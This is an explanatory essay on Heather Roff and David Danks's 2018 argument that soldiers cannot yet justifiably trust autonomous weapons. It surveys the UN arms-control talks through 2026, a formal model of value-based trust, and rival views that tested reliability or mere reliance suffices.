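# Heather Roff and David Danks on the difficulty of trusting autonomous weapons

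## The article and the debate on autonomous weapons

*Trust but Verify* (2018), by Heather Roff and David Danks, is an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics* (volume 17, issue 1, pages 2–20). It concerns whether soldiers can trust weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Roff and Danks conclude that the way armed forces currently buy such weapons, train people and deploy both leaves soldiers no way to develop the trust these weapons call for. They then survey three changes to those practices that might make that trust possible.

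In April 2016, two years before the article appeared, Roff held research posts at Oxford, Arizona State University and the think tank New America. She later advised the US Defense Innovation Board on the project behind the five AI ethics principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, and then became a senior research analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. *Magnifying human confusion*, her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), outlines her career. Danks worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Increment's undated interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* introduces him as a department head and professor of philosophy and psychology there, with a book on mental representation and many papers on how AI systems affect trust and identity.

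Roff and Danks also presented their argument in a set of conference slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. The slides are undated, but they cite a 2015 US Air Force report, and the posts they list for Roff match those she held in April 2016. They probably come from an earlier stage of the same work. In them, Roff and Danks explain what they count as an autonomous weapon, which the article's abstract leaves implicit.

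### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapons system (AWS), by most definitions, is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Roff and Danks add in the slides that the machine must recognise and respond to changes in context, and make plans that go beyond its immediate, or "local", goal.

The additions exclude many weapons. An armed drone ordered to keep a road clear for a convoy would meet the common definition if it fired at any vehicle that matched a stored profile. To meet the stricter definition, its software would also have to detect that refugees had started using the road and plan its own sequence of moves, such as sparing one truck for now to follow it to a rocket launcher.

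The slides also distinguish planning autonomy from learning autonomy, without elaborating. A system with planning autonomy works out its own steps towards a goal, while one with learning autonomy changes how it operates based on experience. A system can have either without the other, as with a chess program that plans but has frozen code, or a spam filter that updates itself but hardly plans. The difference matters to soldiers because a weapon can surprise them without learning anything in the field, since fixed software can produce an unforeseen plan whenever it meets unforeseen circumstances.

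Roff and Danks thought machines of this kind would "probably" arrive in the near future. Simpler ones have since arrived. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Diplomats work with a broader definition, which does not require a weapon to be capable of planning. In a report of 4 September 2026, government experts at the United Nations talks described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the wording might even cover sensors and analytical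 software that only have the potential to feed into a strike. The argument about trust therefore concerns a narrower class of weapons than the one under negotiation, and a good record for simple homing munitions would do little to rebut it.

### Three disputes

Roff and Danks remark in their abstract that earlier discussions had mostly dealt with technology or policy. Much of that discussion concerned the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Whether an object is a lawful target often depends on context, so it is hard to program a list of permissible targets in advance. Roff and Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament group Article 36, raised a less obvious problem in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*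 (2016). The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Roff and Moyes read as a demand for human judgement in each attack. But the law sets no practical limits to what counts as one attack. If a weapon can strike scattered objects of a certain type over a wide area, a commander may approve a single "attack" whose course she can hardly foresee. A government's promise to comply with the law is then worth less than it seems. Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that these will be more accurate than older arms. Roff has some sympathy with this argument in her later essay for CERL. She thinks it perverse to prefer an unguided bomb that may do more harm merely because a person pressed the button. Yet she calls the accuracy of autonomous weapons a red herring, since precision concerns how well a munition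 finds its target, while autonomy concerns how a whole system behaves.

A second dispute was about who would answer for a wrongful death. Commanders are liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but only if a subordinate under their effective control committed them. This rule is hard to apply to a machine. Roff and Moyes report the view that a commander might be guilty of recklessness at most, which international law has no framework for prosecuting in hostilities. Human Rights Watch warned in 2015 of an "accountability gap" in which nobody could answer adequately for what the weapon did. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn held that the weapon, like a soldier, should be subordinate to responsible command; Roff and Moyes objected that he had not explained how to subordinate something that is neither a moral nor a legal agent. Roff suggested comparing near-term weapons with the marine mammals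 that navies use to find mines and divers. An operator who fails to train or look after such an animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty, and the same could hold for a machine. The slides also compare the weapons with working animals, but as a way to build trust.

"Meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep substantive control over the use of force, became the rallying point of the diplomatic debate. Moyes coined the phrase in 2013. By Roff's account he privately regarded it as a political concept, a means of getting states to the negotiating table. The 2016 paper, which the two wrote as a briefing for delegates in Geneva, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, with no real awareness of the situation, does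 not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with the possibility of intervening in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

These conditions apply to design, purchase and training before a war, to attacks during it, and to establishing who was at fault afterwards. The authors leave the required level of each to political choice.

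Many people took "meaningful human control" to mean that a person must pull every trigger. Roff rejects this reading in the CERL essay. She points out that nobody has physical control over an arrow or a shell after its release, and she uses "control" to mean the processes and rules by which people govern the use of weapons. In another briefing paper, of December 2016, she argued that the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" meant essentially the same thing.

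### The United Nations talks

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In August 2018 its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, international consensus went no further, and even supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what it required. In 2023 the member states asked the experts to formulate elements of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiations on that basis grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

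The central phrase changed along the way. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), in its draft of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which lets the required amount vary with the situation. Human Rights Watch (2025), which had long campaigned for meaningful human control, described the new phrase as a related concept.

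The draft explains some of what the phrase requires. Under it, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapons in time. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This clause restricts learning autonomy more than planning autonomy, because a weapon can devise a surprising plan without changing its parameters. The draft also provides for realistic tests, understandable interfaces, and training for commanders and operators, but it does not mention troops who fight beside the weapon without operating it.

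An earlier version had called for effects that were "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement to the experts' consultation, protested at the deletion of these words in January. Some of them seem to have been restored, because American and Russian diplomats pressed for their removal on the last day of the September 2026 session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the original *Washington Post* story, reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that an AI system had selected. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese agency Xinhua, lists among the cuts the demands for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for attention to ethics, but not the phrase "context-appropriate human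 judgement and control". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still judged the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations after the cuts.

The decision fell to a review conference of the convention's members in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that around 100 states wanted those rules to be legally binding, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold's (2026) account for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol had become one to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions by two in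 the morning. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

As of December 2026, states have agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while conceding that it might be seen as falling short. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single government would have a veto.

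### The question Roff and Danks ask

In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland contrasts AI developers, who often describe the right relation between people and machines as one of trust, with lawyers, who usually speak of control. Roff and Danks use the language of trust, asking in their slides when soldiers can trust autonomous weapons in the ways that battle requires. The soldiers who must use such a weapon or fight beside it need good grounds for trust, not just a feeling of confidence.

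Resolving all three disputes would not settle whether soldiers can trust an autonomous weapon. Suppose that lawyers have approved a weapon, that a named commander answers for it, and that she has limited its area and hours of operation. An infantryman on its flank still has to decide whether to trust it to cover him as he crosses open ground. He cannot learn from the legal review what the weapon will do if the enemy appears somewhere unexpected. Conversely, soldiers might have good reason to rely on an illegal weapon.

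Predictability is the first of Roff and Moyes's conditions for human control, yet Roff and Danks argue in their abstract that weapons deserving the name "autonomous" will lack strong predictability in the complex, changing conditions of war. If they are right, such weapons will be hard to control as well as hard to trust. Roff's broad understanding of control partly addresses this problem, because limits on where and for how long a weapon operates can narrow the range of outcomes even when nobody can forecast each move. That may be enough for a commander judging the risks of an attack, but it helps an infantryman much less, because his life may depend on a particular move.

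Roff's two collaborations are also in some tension. With Moyes she recommends that the law treat autonomous weapons as tools, so that existing rules apply to the people who use them. With Danks she describes them as "not mere tools, but not moral agents". The positions are compatible if the first is about who is accountable for the weapon and the second is about what a soldier can expect from it. But it would be harsh to hold a soldier fully accountable for a tool whose behaviour he could not have anticipated.

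Roff and Danks take no side in the abstract on whether to ban autonomous weapons. They argue that reliability will not be enough, because soldiers need the deeper trust that comes from understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions, and that current practice prevents this trust from developing. Campaigners can cite this as a reason for a ban, but military planners can also treat it as a list of faults to fix. Roff and Danks evidently think the faults are worth trying to fix, since they go on to survey changes that would permit "appropriate, ethical use". Someone who accepts their diagnosis but finds the remedies impractical has good reason to support a ban.

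## Why Roff and Danks hold that soldiers cannot yet trust an autonomous weapon

Roff and Danks's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of trust. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) writes that he trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down. He does not need to know why it behaves as it does, but he stops trusting it if it starts to surprise him. He trusts his wife even when she surprises him, because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

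Danks's trust in his computer is reliability-based trust, labelled "thin" in the slides. It rests on knowing what something will do in familiar conditions. A soldier can have this kind of trust even in a poor machine. If he knows that his radio cuts out in heavy rain, he can plan around the fault. Danks's trust in his wife is interpersonal trust, labelled "thick", and rests on knowing why someone acts.

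Only interpersonal trust extends to new situations. LaRosa and Danks (2018) explain why in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, a paper about doctors and patients. On their account, trusting means making oneself vulnerable because of what one expects another to do, intend or be capable of. Expectations that come only from past behaviour give no basis for judging a truly new case. A car's record of starting every morning for five years does not help its owner guess whether it will start after a flood. But someone who knows a friend's values and intentions can roughly predict what she would do in a situation new to both of them.

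People acquire this understanding of each other easily. Danks points out that humans reason in much the same way from different "raw ingredients" (their beliefs, desires and experiences), so they constantly infer one another's motives without noticing. LaRosa and Danks allow that people can understand an artefact in this way too, though far less often. The argument about weapons is that soldiers lack this understanding at present, which leaves open whether they could one day trust an autonomous weapon.

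### The argument in five steps

Taken together, the slides and the abstract of Roff and Danks yield the following argument:

1. Soldiers need only reliability-based trust in ordinary equipment.
2. Soldiers need interpersonal trust in one another, because war changes quickly and training cannot cover every situation.
3. A weapon that deserves the name "autonomous" will not be predictable enough for reliability-based trust.
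4. Soldiers are unlikely to know such a weapon's reasons for acting, and human ideas of belief and desire may not fit it, so they lack interpersonal trust as well.
5. Armed forces currently acquire, train with and deploy weapons in ways that give soldiers no means of gaining interpersonal trust.

If all five premises hold, soldiers have no way to trust the weapon. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that no other kind of trust would be enough. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, lists Roff and Danks among writers who treat trust too simply.

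Step 1 is the least controversial. In their slides, Roff and Danks describe the "why" of a vehicle or a rifle as purely mechanistic. A rifleman needs to know that his weapon will fire when he pulls the trigger and roughly how often it jams, but he doesn't need a theory of what it is trying to achieve.

The case for step 2 is that an infantryman must count on his comrades to do something sensible after the plan has collapsed, and no drill can specify in advance what that will be. LaRosa and Danks's account of roles can explain how such trust extends to strangers on whom soldiers often rely, such as a medic from another unit. A customer trusts a mechanic she has just met because she assumes the garage would not employ someone without the skills. What people can infer from a role depends on what defines it. A refuse collector's role consists mostly of a behaviour, collecting the rubbish on Wednesdays,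 so it supports only reliability-based trust. A doctor's role consists of knowledge and values, so a patient can presume something about the doctor's reasons at their first meeting. A medic's badge presumably works like a doctor's licence. Interpersonal trust between soldiers therefore does not require long acquaintance, provided that some institution vouches for the stranger.

### Why a good record may not be enough

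Step 3 follows partly from what autonomy means. Danks writes that definitions vary but share the idea that autonomous systems make substantive decisions and plans of their own, and so can act differently than expected. A car that did the same thing every time it met the same conditions would be automatic, not autonomous. Buyers often want autonomy because it allows unexpected behavior. Danks's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. The move was right, but nobody could have foreseen it by expecting AlphaGo to play like a human.

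In war, unlike in a board game, conditions can change, and the enemy will try to change them. Danks told Increment that developers are good at building systems that work very reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building systems that recognise which context they are in or notice that it has changed. A weapon's long record of success is therefore least informative when conditions change. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign, and Danks expects adversaries to work hard at similar tricks against weapons. Such an attack does not change the weapon's code, so an inspection beforehand would find nothing wrong.

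*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British defence training tool from the Centre for Military Ethics, summarises Roff and Danks's article as a contrast between "predictable" autonomy, which follows predefined rules, and "adaptive" autonomy, which learns and changes its behaviour. This account of the problem is narrower than theirs because it leaves out the surprises that come from a weapon's planning, which freezing its software before battle would not prevent.

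The argument depends most on step 3. If it is false, soldiers can treat an autonomous weapon as they treat a rifle, and it no longer matters whether they understand its reasons. Step 3 is also easier to dispute than it looks, because only part of it is true by definition. An autonomous weapon can, by definition, do unexpected things, but whether those things will endanger the soldiers beside it is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one weapon to another. Step 3 also depends on how predictable a weapon must be, and those who rely on testing think a known failure rate is enough.

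### Why soldiers do not know the weapon's reasons

If reliability does not give soldiers grounds for trust, simply watching the weapon will not let them understand it as they understand a comrade. Danks explains why with the example of a self-driving car. A human driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down, because a child may be running after it. Passengers in a self-driving car expect it to do the same, but its software may register only an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed. Until then the car may have driven just as a careful person would, and its passengers may have assumed that it cared about children's safety, though nothing in its software corresponds to such a concern.

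LaRosa and Danks cite psychological research showing that people project their own values and beliefs onto others unless they have evidence to the contrary. When soldiers with the same training do this with each other, they are often roughly right. When they do it with a machine, they feel interpersonal trust without the grounds for it, which in battle may be worse than open suspicion.

Roff and Danks word step 4 cautiously in the slides, saying that soldiers are "unlikely" to know the weapon's reasons and that human concepts "need not" apply to it, particularly if it learns. Critics reply that machines could explain their actions, or that soldiers don't need to know a weapon's reasons, but neither reply shows that soldiers know those reasons now.

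The slides describe autonomous weapons as "not mere tools, but not moral agents". Like soldiers, the weapons act in new ways in familiar settings and adapt to unfamiliar ones, but like equipment, they lack human beliefs, desires and reasons. Soldiers would therefore have to trust them as they trust one another, but without the features on which they normally base that trust. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, reports that Roff and Danks question the habit of classing an autonomous system either as a tool, which people can trust if it is reliable, or as "a moral agent with values and preferences", for which the threshold for trust would be much higher. Mayer, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, still finds the contrast useful, because an autonomous system relies on something like judgement, and trusting that judgement takes a deeper understanding of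 the system's values and preferences.

In their abstract, Roff and Danks ask soldiers to understand the weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", but in their slides they deny that it has beliefs of the human kind. The two statements are compatible if "values" means whatever the system prioritizes when it chooses between actions. A weapon can rank speed above caution, for example, without caring about either. But then soldiers cannot learn its values by imagining themselves in its place, as they would with another person, so someone has to teach them what those values are.

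### Why current practice offers no remedy

According to step 5, nobody teaches them. Roff and Danks assert this more than they argue for it in the slides and the abstract, but their other work lends it some support. LaRosa and Danks distinguish two ways of defining a medical machine's function. If its function is to stitch an incision in front of its camera, a doctor decides whether the case is suitable, and regulators can apply ordinary performance standards. If its function is to find the treatment that best balances a patient's interests, the machine has to judge the context itself. Regulators then cannot write clear performance standards, because they do not know in advance which contexts it will meet. A weapon that selects its own targets in changing conditions has an open-ended function of this second kind, so it will be hard to certify under a purchasing system built around performance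 standards.

Roff described similar trouble in a 2024 podcast for the Carnegie Council, although by then she objected to using the word "trust" for autonomous systems at all. She said that writing requirements for autonomy is a "big, big, big problem" and that methods of testing and evaluating autonomous systems are still at an early stage. If buyers cannot specify how a weapon should behave in unforeseen circumstances, they can hardly tell soldiers what to expect of it.

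Step 5 is also the reason the conclusion says "yet". Steps 3 and 4 describe features of the machines that engineers would find hard to change. Danks considers making self-driving cars think more like people so that passengers could interpret them, and says it would mean a massive change in research and development. Step 5 concerns procurement and training, which an armed force can decide to change, as Roff and Danks propose in their three remedies.

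### Clearing a room

Danks illustrates the difficulty to Increment by imagining that he tells a robot, "Clear this room of hostile forces." He would not know in advance how it would move through the room or what it would consider hostile.

A soldier waiting in the corridor can predict that the robot, if it works as designed, will enter the room, search it, and attack whatever it classifies as hostile. He may not mind being unable to predict its path, provided he stays out of the way, but not knowing what it will classify as hostile is far more serious. The room might hold a surrendering fighter, a civilian gripping a metal pipe, or a comrade who came in through another door. Danks says that what matters is predictability "with regard to what you intended", and once that is lost, people can no longer trust the system.

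The example also shows a limit of the comparison with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's moves looked strange, but nobody doubted its goal, because the rules of Go define winning. What counts as a hostile person is less clearly defined. Like AlphaGo, the robot may choose means that surprise the soldier, but it may also interpret the order in a way he didn't expect.

Danks says that to judge whether the robot will do the right thing in a surprising situation, a person has to know what it prioritises, how it "values the world" and what actions are available to it. Suppose the soldier knows that the robot ranks avoiding harm to unarmed people above speed, treats any unidentified person as unarmed until it detects a weapon, and can call for surrender as well as shoot. He still cannot predict its route, but he can infer that it will probably hold its fire if it finds a family behind an overturned table, even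 if no test included such a scene. He can also see where it might go wrong, for instance by mistaking a pipe for a rifle. He could learn neither of these things from a test report stating that the robot had cleared 98 out of 100 rooms correctly.

Danks doubts that anyone in a military chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon. In modern Western forces, the person who deploys a weapon is held responsible for its failures, so militaries have a strong reason not to use it until they trust it. This restraint protects the infantryman only if the responsible officer is well informed about the weapon and is not desperate.

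### Why more autonomy can mean less trust

The paradoxical conclusion of the slides is that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. More freedom to plan and adapt makes a weapon more capable, which one would expect to inspire confidence, but it also makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. This erodes reliability-based trust, and the added freedom does nothing to help soldiers understand the weapon. Danks notices the same irony in self-driving cars, whose flexible decision-making makes them both valuable and hard to trust.

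Autonomy does not have this effect among people. An army gives an experienced sergeant more discretion than a recruit because her superiors understand how she thinks. The paradox therefore depends on step 4, and would weaken if soldiers understood their machines as well as they understand a good sergeant. This may be why the slides limit the paradox to the near future.

Some evidence suggests that troops feel as the paradox predicts. *Trust but verify: US troops, artificial intelligence and an uneasy partnership*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute in January 2024, reports an experiment on American service members' attitudes to military AI. They trusted machines more when humans supervised them, when the machines had non-lethal uses such as gathering intelligence, and when the machines seldom misidentified targets. The experiment measured how much service members trusted the machines,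 so it cannot show whether that trust was justified. It also used "fully autonomous" to mean unsupervised, which differs somewhat from the ability to plan and adapt that Roff and Danks have in mind.

Armed forces cannot easily solve the trust problem by choosing predictable machines. Mayer points out that an enemy who watches a predictable system a few times may learn to anticipate and counter it. Designers can vary the system's behaviour, but then its own side finds it harder to trust. Interpersonal trust would help, since a soldier who knew the weapon's priorities could make sense of movements that baffled the enemy. Commanders also have reasons to give machines more freedom whether or not anyone trusts them. Mayer cites virtual experiments by the US Army in which people tended to micromanage their drone swarms and consistently lost to forces under AI control.

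### A formal model of trust in shared values

Roff and Danks's distinction inspired an attempt to calculate interpersonal trust. In *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019), Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues consider software agents, programs that act on their own and must choose which other agents to rely on. The paper opens with Leonidas, the Spartan king who trusted his outnumbered men to stand and fight at Thermopylae. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest that the values he shared with his men explain this trust better than his having fought beside them before.

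In the model, agent A's trust in agent B to perform some action is a weighted sum:

trust = α × (trust from B's reliability) + β × (trust from A's knowledge of B)

The weights α and β fix how much each part counts. If A has no record of B's past behaviour, the reliability term is zero and only knowledge remains. Chhogyal and colleagues then concentrate on one sort of knowledge, that of B's values, and score it as follows:

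score = (number of values A and B share) − (number of A's values that conflict with B's)

In their example, A holds the values a, b, c and d, and B holds a, b, e, f and g, where e and f both oppose c. The agents share a and b, which adds 2 to the score. The only one of A's values that B's values oppose is c, which subtracts 1 even though both e and f oppose it. The score is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. The values d and g don't affect the score because the other agent has no value that matches or opposes them.

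The letters could stand for the concerns of a soldier who values protecting comrades (a), sparing civilians (b), stealth (c) and saving ammunition (d). The machine also gives weight to the first two, but it favours speed and heavy fire, both of which spoil stealth. The machine scores 1. The sum gives stealth the same weight as civilian lives, and Chhogyal and colleagues acknowledge that they left out preferences among values.

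They also extend the score to chains, in which A asks B for something and B must pick a third agent, C, to do part of the work. If C holds a, e and a further value, h, that opposes g, it scores 1 when B consults only its own values. When B also considers A's values, C scores 0 under a "bold" rule, which credits any value C shares with either A or B, and −1 under a "cautious" rule, which credits only values that all three hold. An officer can therefore find a machine trustworthy by his own values, but untrustworthy once he also considers those of the infantryman who must advance beside it.

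All these calculations assume that A knows B's values for certain, because programmers have written them in explicitly and every agent can see them. Chhogyal and colleagues call this "quite a strong assumption" and suggest using the values that A believes B to have. A soldier can use the model to work out how far to trust a machine whose values he knows, but by step 4 he does not know them, and relying on his beliefs could give him the wrong score. If he is wrong about the civilians, and the machine in fact gives priority to something that conflicts with sparing them, then he and the machine share one value and conflict on two. The true score is −1, but he still calculates 1.

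## Two rival views: tested reliability is enough, or trust is the wrong standard

A soldier can know a machine's record without knowing its values, and some philosophers think a good enough record is all he needs. If they are right, Roff and Danks's argument fails at step 3, which denies that an autonomous weapon can be predictable enough. Others object that trust applies only between people, so it makes no sense to ask how soldiers could come to trust a weapon.

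### Reliable for what, and for whom

The philosopher Nathan Wood rejects the common criticism that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use lawfully because they may fail to tell soldiers from civilians. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), he argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability. Even measured only by how often it jams, a rifle is more reliable in a forest than in a swamp, and more reliable in a swamp than in a sandy desert. Reliability also depends on the user, since a marine who keeps sand out of the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. Wood therefore asks whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. The answer limits how, when and where armed forces may use the weapon, but it does not justify a verdict on autonomous weapons as a class.

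One of Wood's examples, the anti-radiation missile, is already in service. It homes in on the strongest radio source it detects and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If fired into an area that contains both, it may well hit the wrong one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames whoever fired the missile there. He also imagines a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within strict limits of time and place. He argues that artillery crews who shell such a trench make no new judgements between rounds, so the machine's lack of supervision arguably raises no special problem.

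The trench example is less reassuring for the attacker's own infantry. Gunners stop shelling a trench before friendly troops enter it, but an autonomous system might well fight alongside them. A soldier who drops into the trench needs to know whether the machine will identify him as friendly.

In his 2026 paper, Wood analyses trust using the work of Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words connected with trust and sorted them into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up "performance trust" and the last two "moral trust". A weapon can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a system that never fails to find and destroy vehicles is capable and reliable, but it is not ethical if it takes no account of nearby civilians. A system that often holds its fire may be more ethical for doing so but less reliable at striking.

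Wood then considers an opaque system, one whose inner workings nobody can follow, that succeeds in tests under a great many conditions. He thinks people could reasonably regard it as capable and reliable. If it always held back when a target was unclear or many civilians were likely to die, they could also call it ethical, though the word is awkward for a machine. They could then trust it on three of the four dimensions without seeing how it reasons. Wood adds that human minds are opaque too, yet people trust one another in all four ways.

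The comparison with human minds is weaker than it looks because, as Danks points out, people can guess at each other's reasons from their own but cannot do this with a machine. In Wood's example, the machine is called "ethical" because of how it behaves in tests, so trust in it is still reliability-based in Roff and Danks's terms. Suppose the machine held its fire in every test because the people it spared wore civilian clothes. It might then attack villagers in army surplus jackets, and no one could have predicted this from its test record.

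### What a test record leaves out

Roff and Danks can reply that test results are evidence only about the conditions tested. Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this result applies to battle only if the mix of conditions there is the same as in the trials, and an enemy will try to prevent that.

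Past reliability can be a poor guide even when no enemy is interfering. On the 737 Max, Boeing moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and used software to make it handle like the older model. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, write that Boeing trusted this software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. Faulty sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed within months of each other, killing everyone on board. The software was not AI, and its task was far simpler than choosing targets.

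Wood can accept much of this. He warns against assuming that a weapon that is reliable in the laboratory is reliable everywhere, and he would restrict each weapon to the uses for which it is reliable. That works well for a missile with a known weakness but less well for a weapon that plans and adapts, since armies would buy such a weapon largely to cope with the unexpected, and conditions may change after its launch. Testing may justify relying on the weapon if a commander can keep it to familiar conditions. Otherwise, she and her soldiers need some other basis for predicting what it will do.

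Familiarity with a weapon might help soldiers predict its behaviour. Wood notes that a dog's owner can foresee behaviour that would surprise a stranger, and he later builds on this comparison to propose that soldiers act as the machines' handlers. A specialist who works with a weapon every day may well learn to anticipate what it will do, but an infantryman who first saw it that morning has not had time to learn.

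Soldiers also might not need to understand the weapon's values. Philosophers have debated a similar point about civilians in counter-insurgency wars. Thomas Simpson argued in 2011 that civilians could not rationally trust an army of robots, because robots cannot act from good character. The opposing argument is that civilians seldom know the character of human soldiers either, because orders and the threat of punishment hide soldiers' motives, and foreign troops may not share local values. Civilians can more easily judge whether soldiers do what their role requires, and they could judge robots the same way.

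This is plausible where the role is narrow. A checkpoint robot's role might be to search cars and never fire first, and local people could soon see whether it kept to that. But "cover my advance" is as open-ended as the medical functions that LaRosa and Danks thought hard to regulate, so a soldier who knew the machine's role could still predict little of what it would do.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also cited reliability in February 2026, when it publicly refused to let the US defence department, now styled the Department of War, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, though the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. It had offered to do joint research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. A department spokesman,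 quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, denied any wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but demanded access "for all lawful purposes" and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) takes its headline from an undersecretary's reply. By 5 March the company was planning to challenge government penalties in court, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Like Wood, Anthropic treated unreliability as a limit on present use. But Amodei also said that without proper oversight the systems could not exercise the "critical judgment" of trained troops, which is closer to Roff and Danks's concern.

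### Reliance without trust

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that "trust" is the wrong word for AI. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, a person trusts someone when she predicts, on the evidence, that he will do what she expects. The affective account adds that he must act out of goodwill towards her. On the normative account, he must act from a commitment to her, and others must be able to hold him responsible if he breaks it. Ryan argues that AI meets only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance, which is less than trust. People feel betrayed when a friend they trust gives away a secret, but only disappointed when a lift they rely on breaks down.

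Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for its makers and users to shift the blame for harm onto it. He does not object to trusting the people and organisations behind the machine. On this view, a soldier could trust the engineers who built a weapon and the officer who deployed it, and they could betray him, but he could only rely on the weapon.

Ryan takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him but do not trust him. Yet they know why he behaves well, so they can foresee what he would do in a situation that has never arisen, such as the repeal of the law. They understand his priorities even though they cannot count on his goodwill, and Roff and Danks want soldiers to have that kind of understanding.

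The 2018 argument therefore still holds with "justified reliance in new conditions" in place of "trust". Its steps concern what soldiers can predict and understand, and none requires a machine to be capable of goodwill. The conclusion would still be that soldiers lack good grounds for relying on the weapon, but the argument would no longer suggest that a machine could be loyal.

The new wording weakens the argument in one respect, because understanding a weapon's priorities becomes only one way to justify relying on it. A mechanical stop that prevented a gun from turning towards friendly lines would protect the soldiers there even in circumstances nobody had foreseen, and even if they knew nothing about the gun's software. Engineers can probably guard against only a few dangers this simply, and no mechanical stop will prevent a machine from shooting a man who is trying to surrender. But each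 such safeguard reduces how much soldiers need to understand about the weapon.

A different objection to the language of trust is political. In *Trusting technology to wage war*, an article in *Critical Military Studies*, Troath (2024) examines American, British and Australian defence documents and finds that they treat trust largely as a condition for adopting new weapons. The US defence department values trust because it "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". Britain's defence ministry wants to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" its development of AI. Troath argues that this language sidelines the questions of whom armed forces will use the weapons against and for what purposes.

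Troath recounts the political history of the phrase "trust but verify." Ronald Reagan used it about arms control, explaining that he would rather bet on American technology than on Soviet promises. Roff and Danks use it in their title to refer to technology that itself needs verifying.

Troath's criticism does not refute Roff and Danks's argument about what soldiers can justifiably expect of a weapon, but it shows that solving that problem would settle little else. An army could give its soldiers excellent grounds for relying on a weapon and then use it in an unjust war. Military planners could also invoke warranted trust to speed up the purchase of weapons they had already decided to buy.

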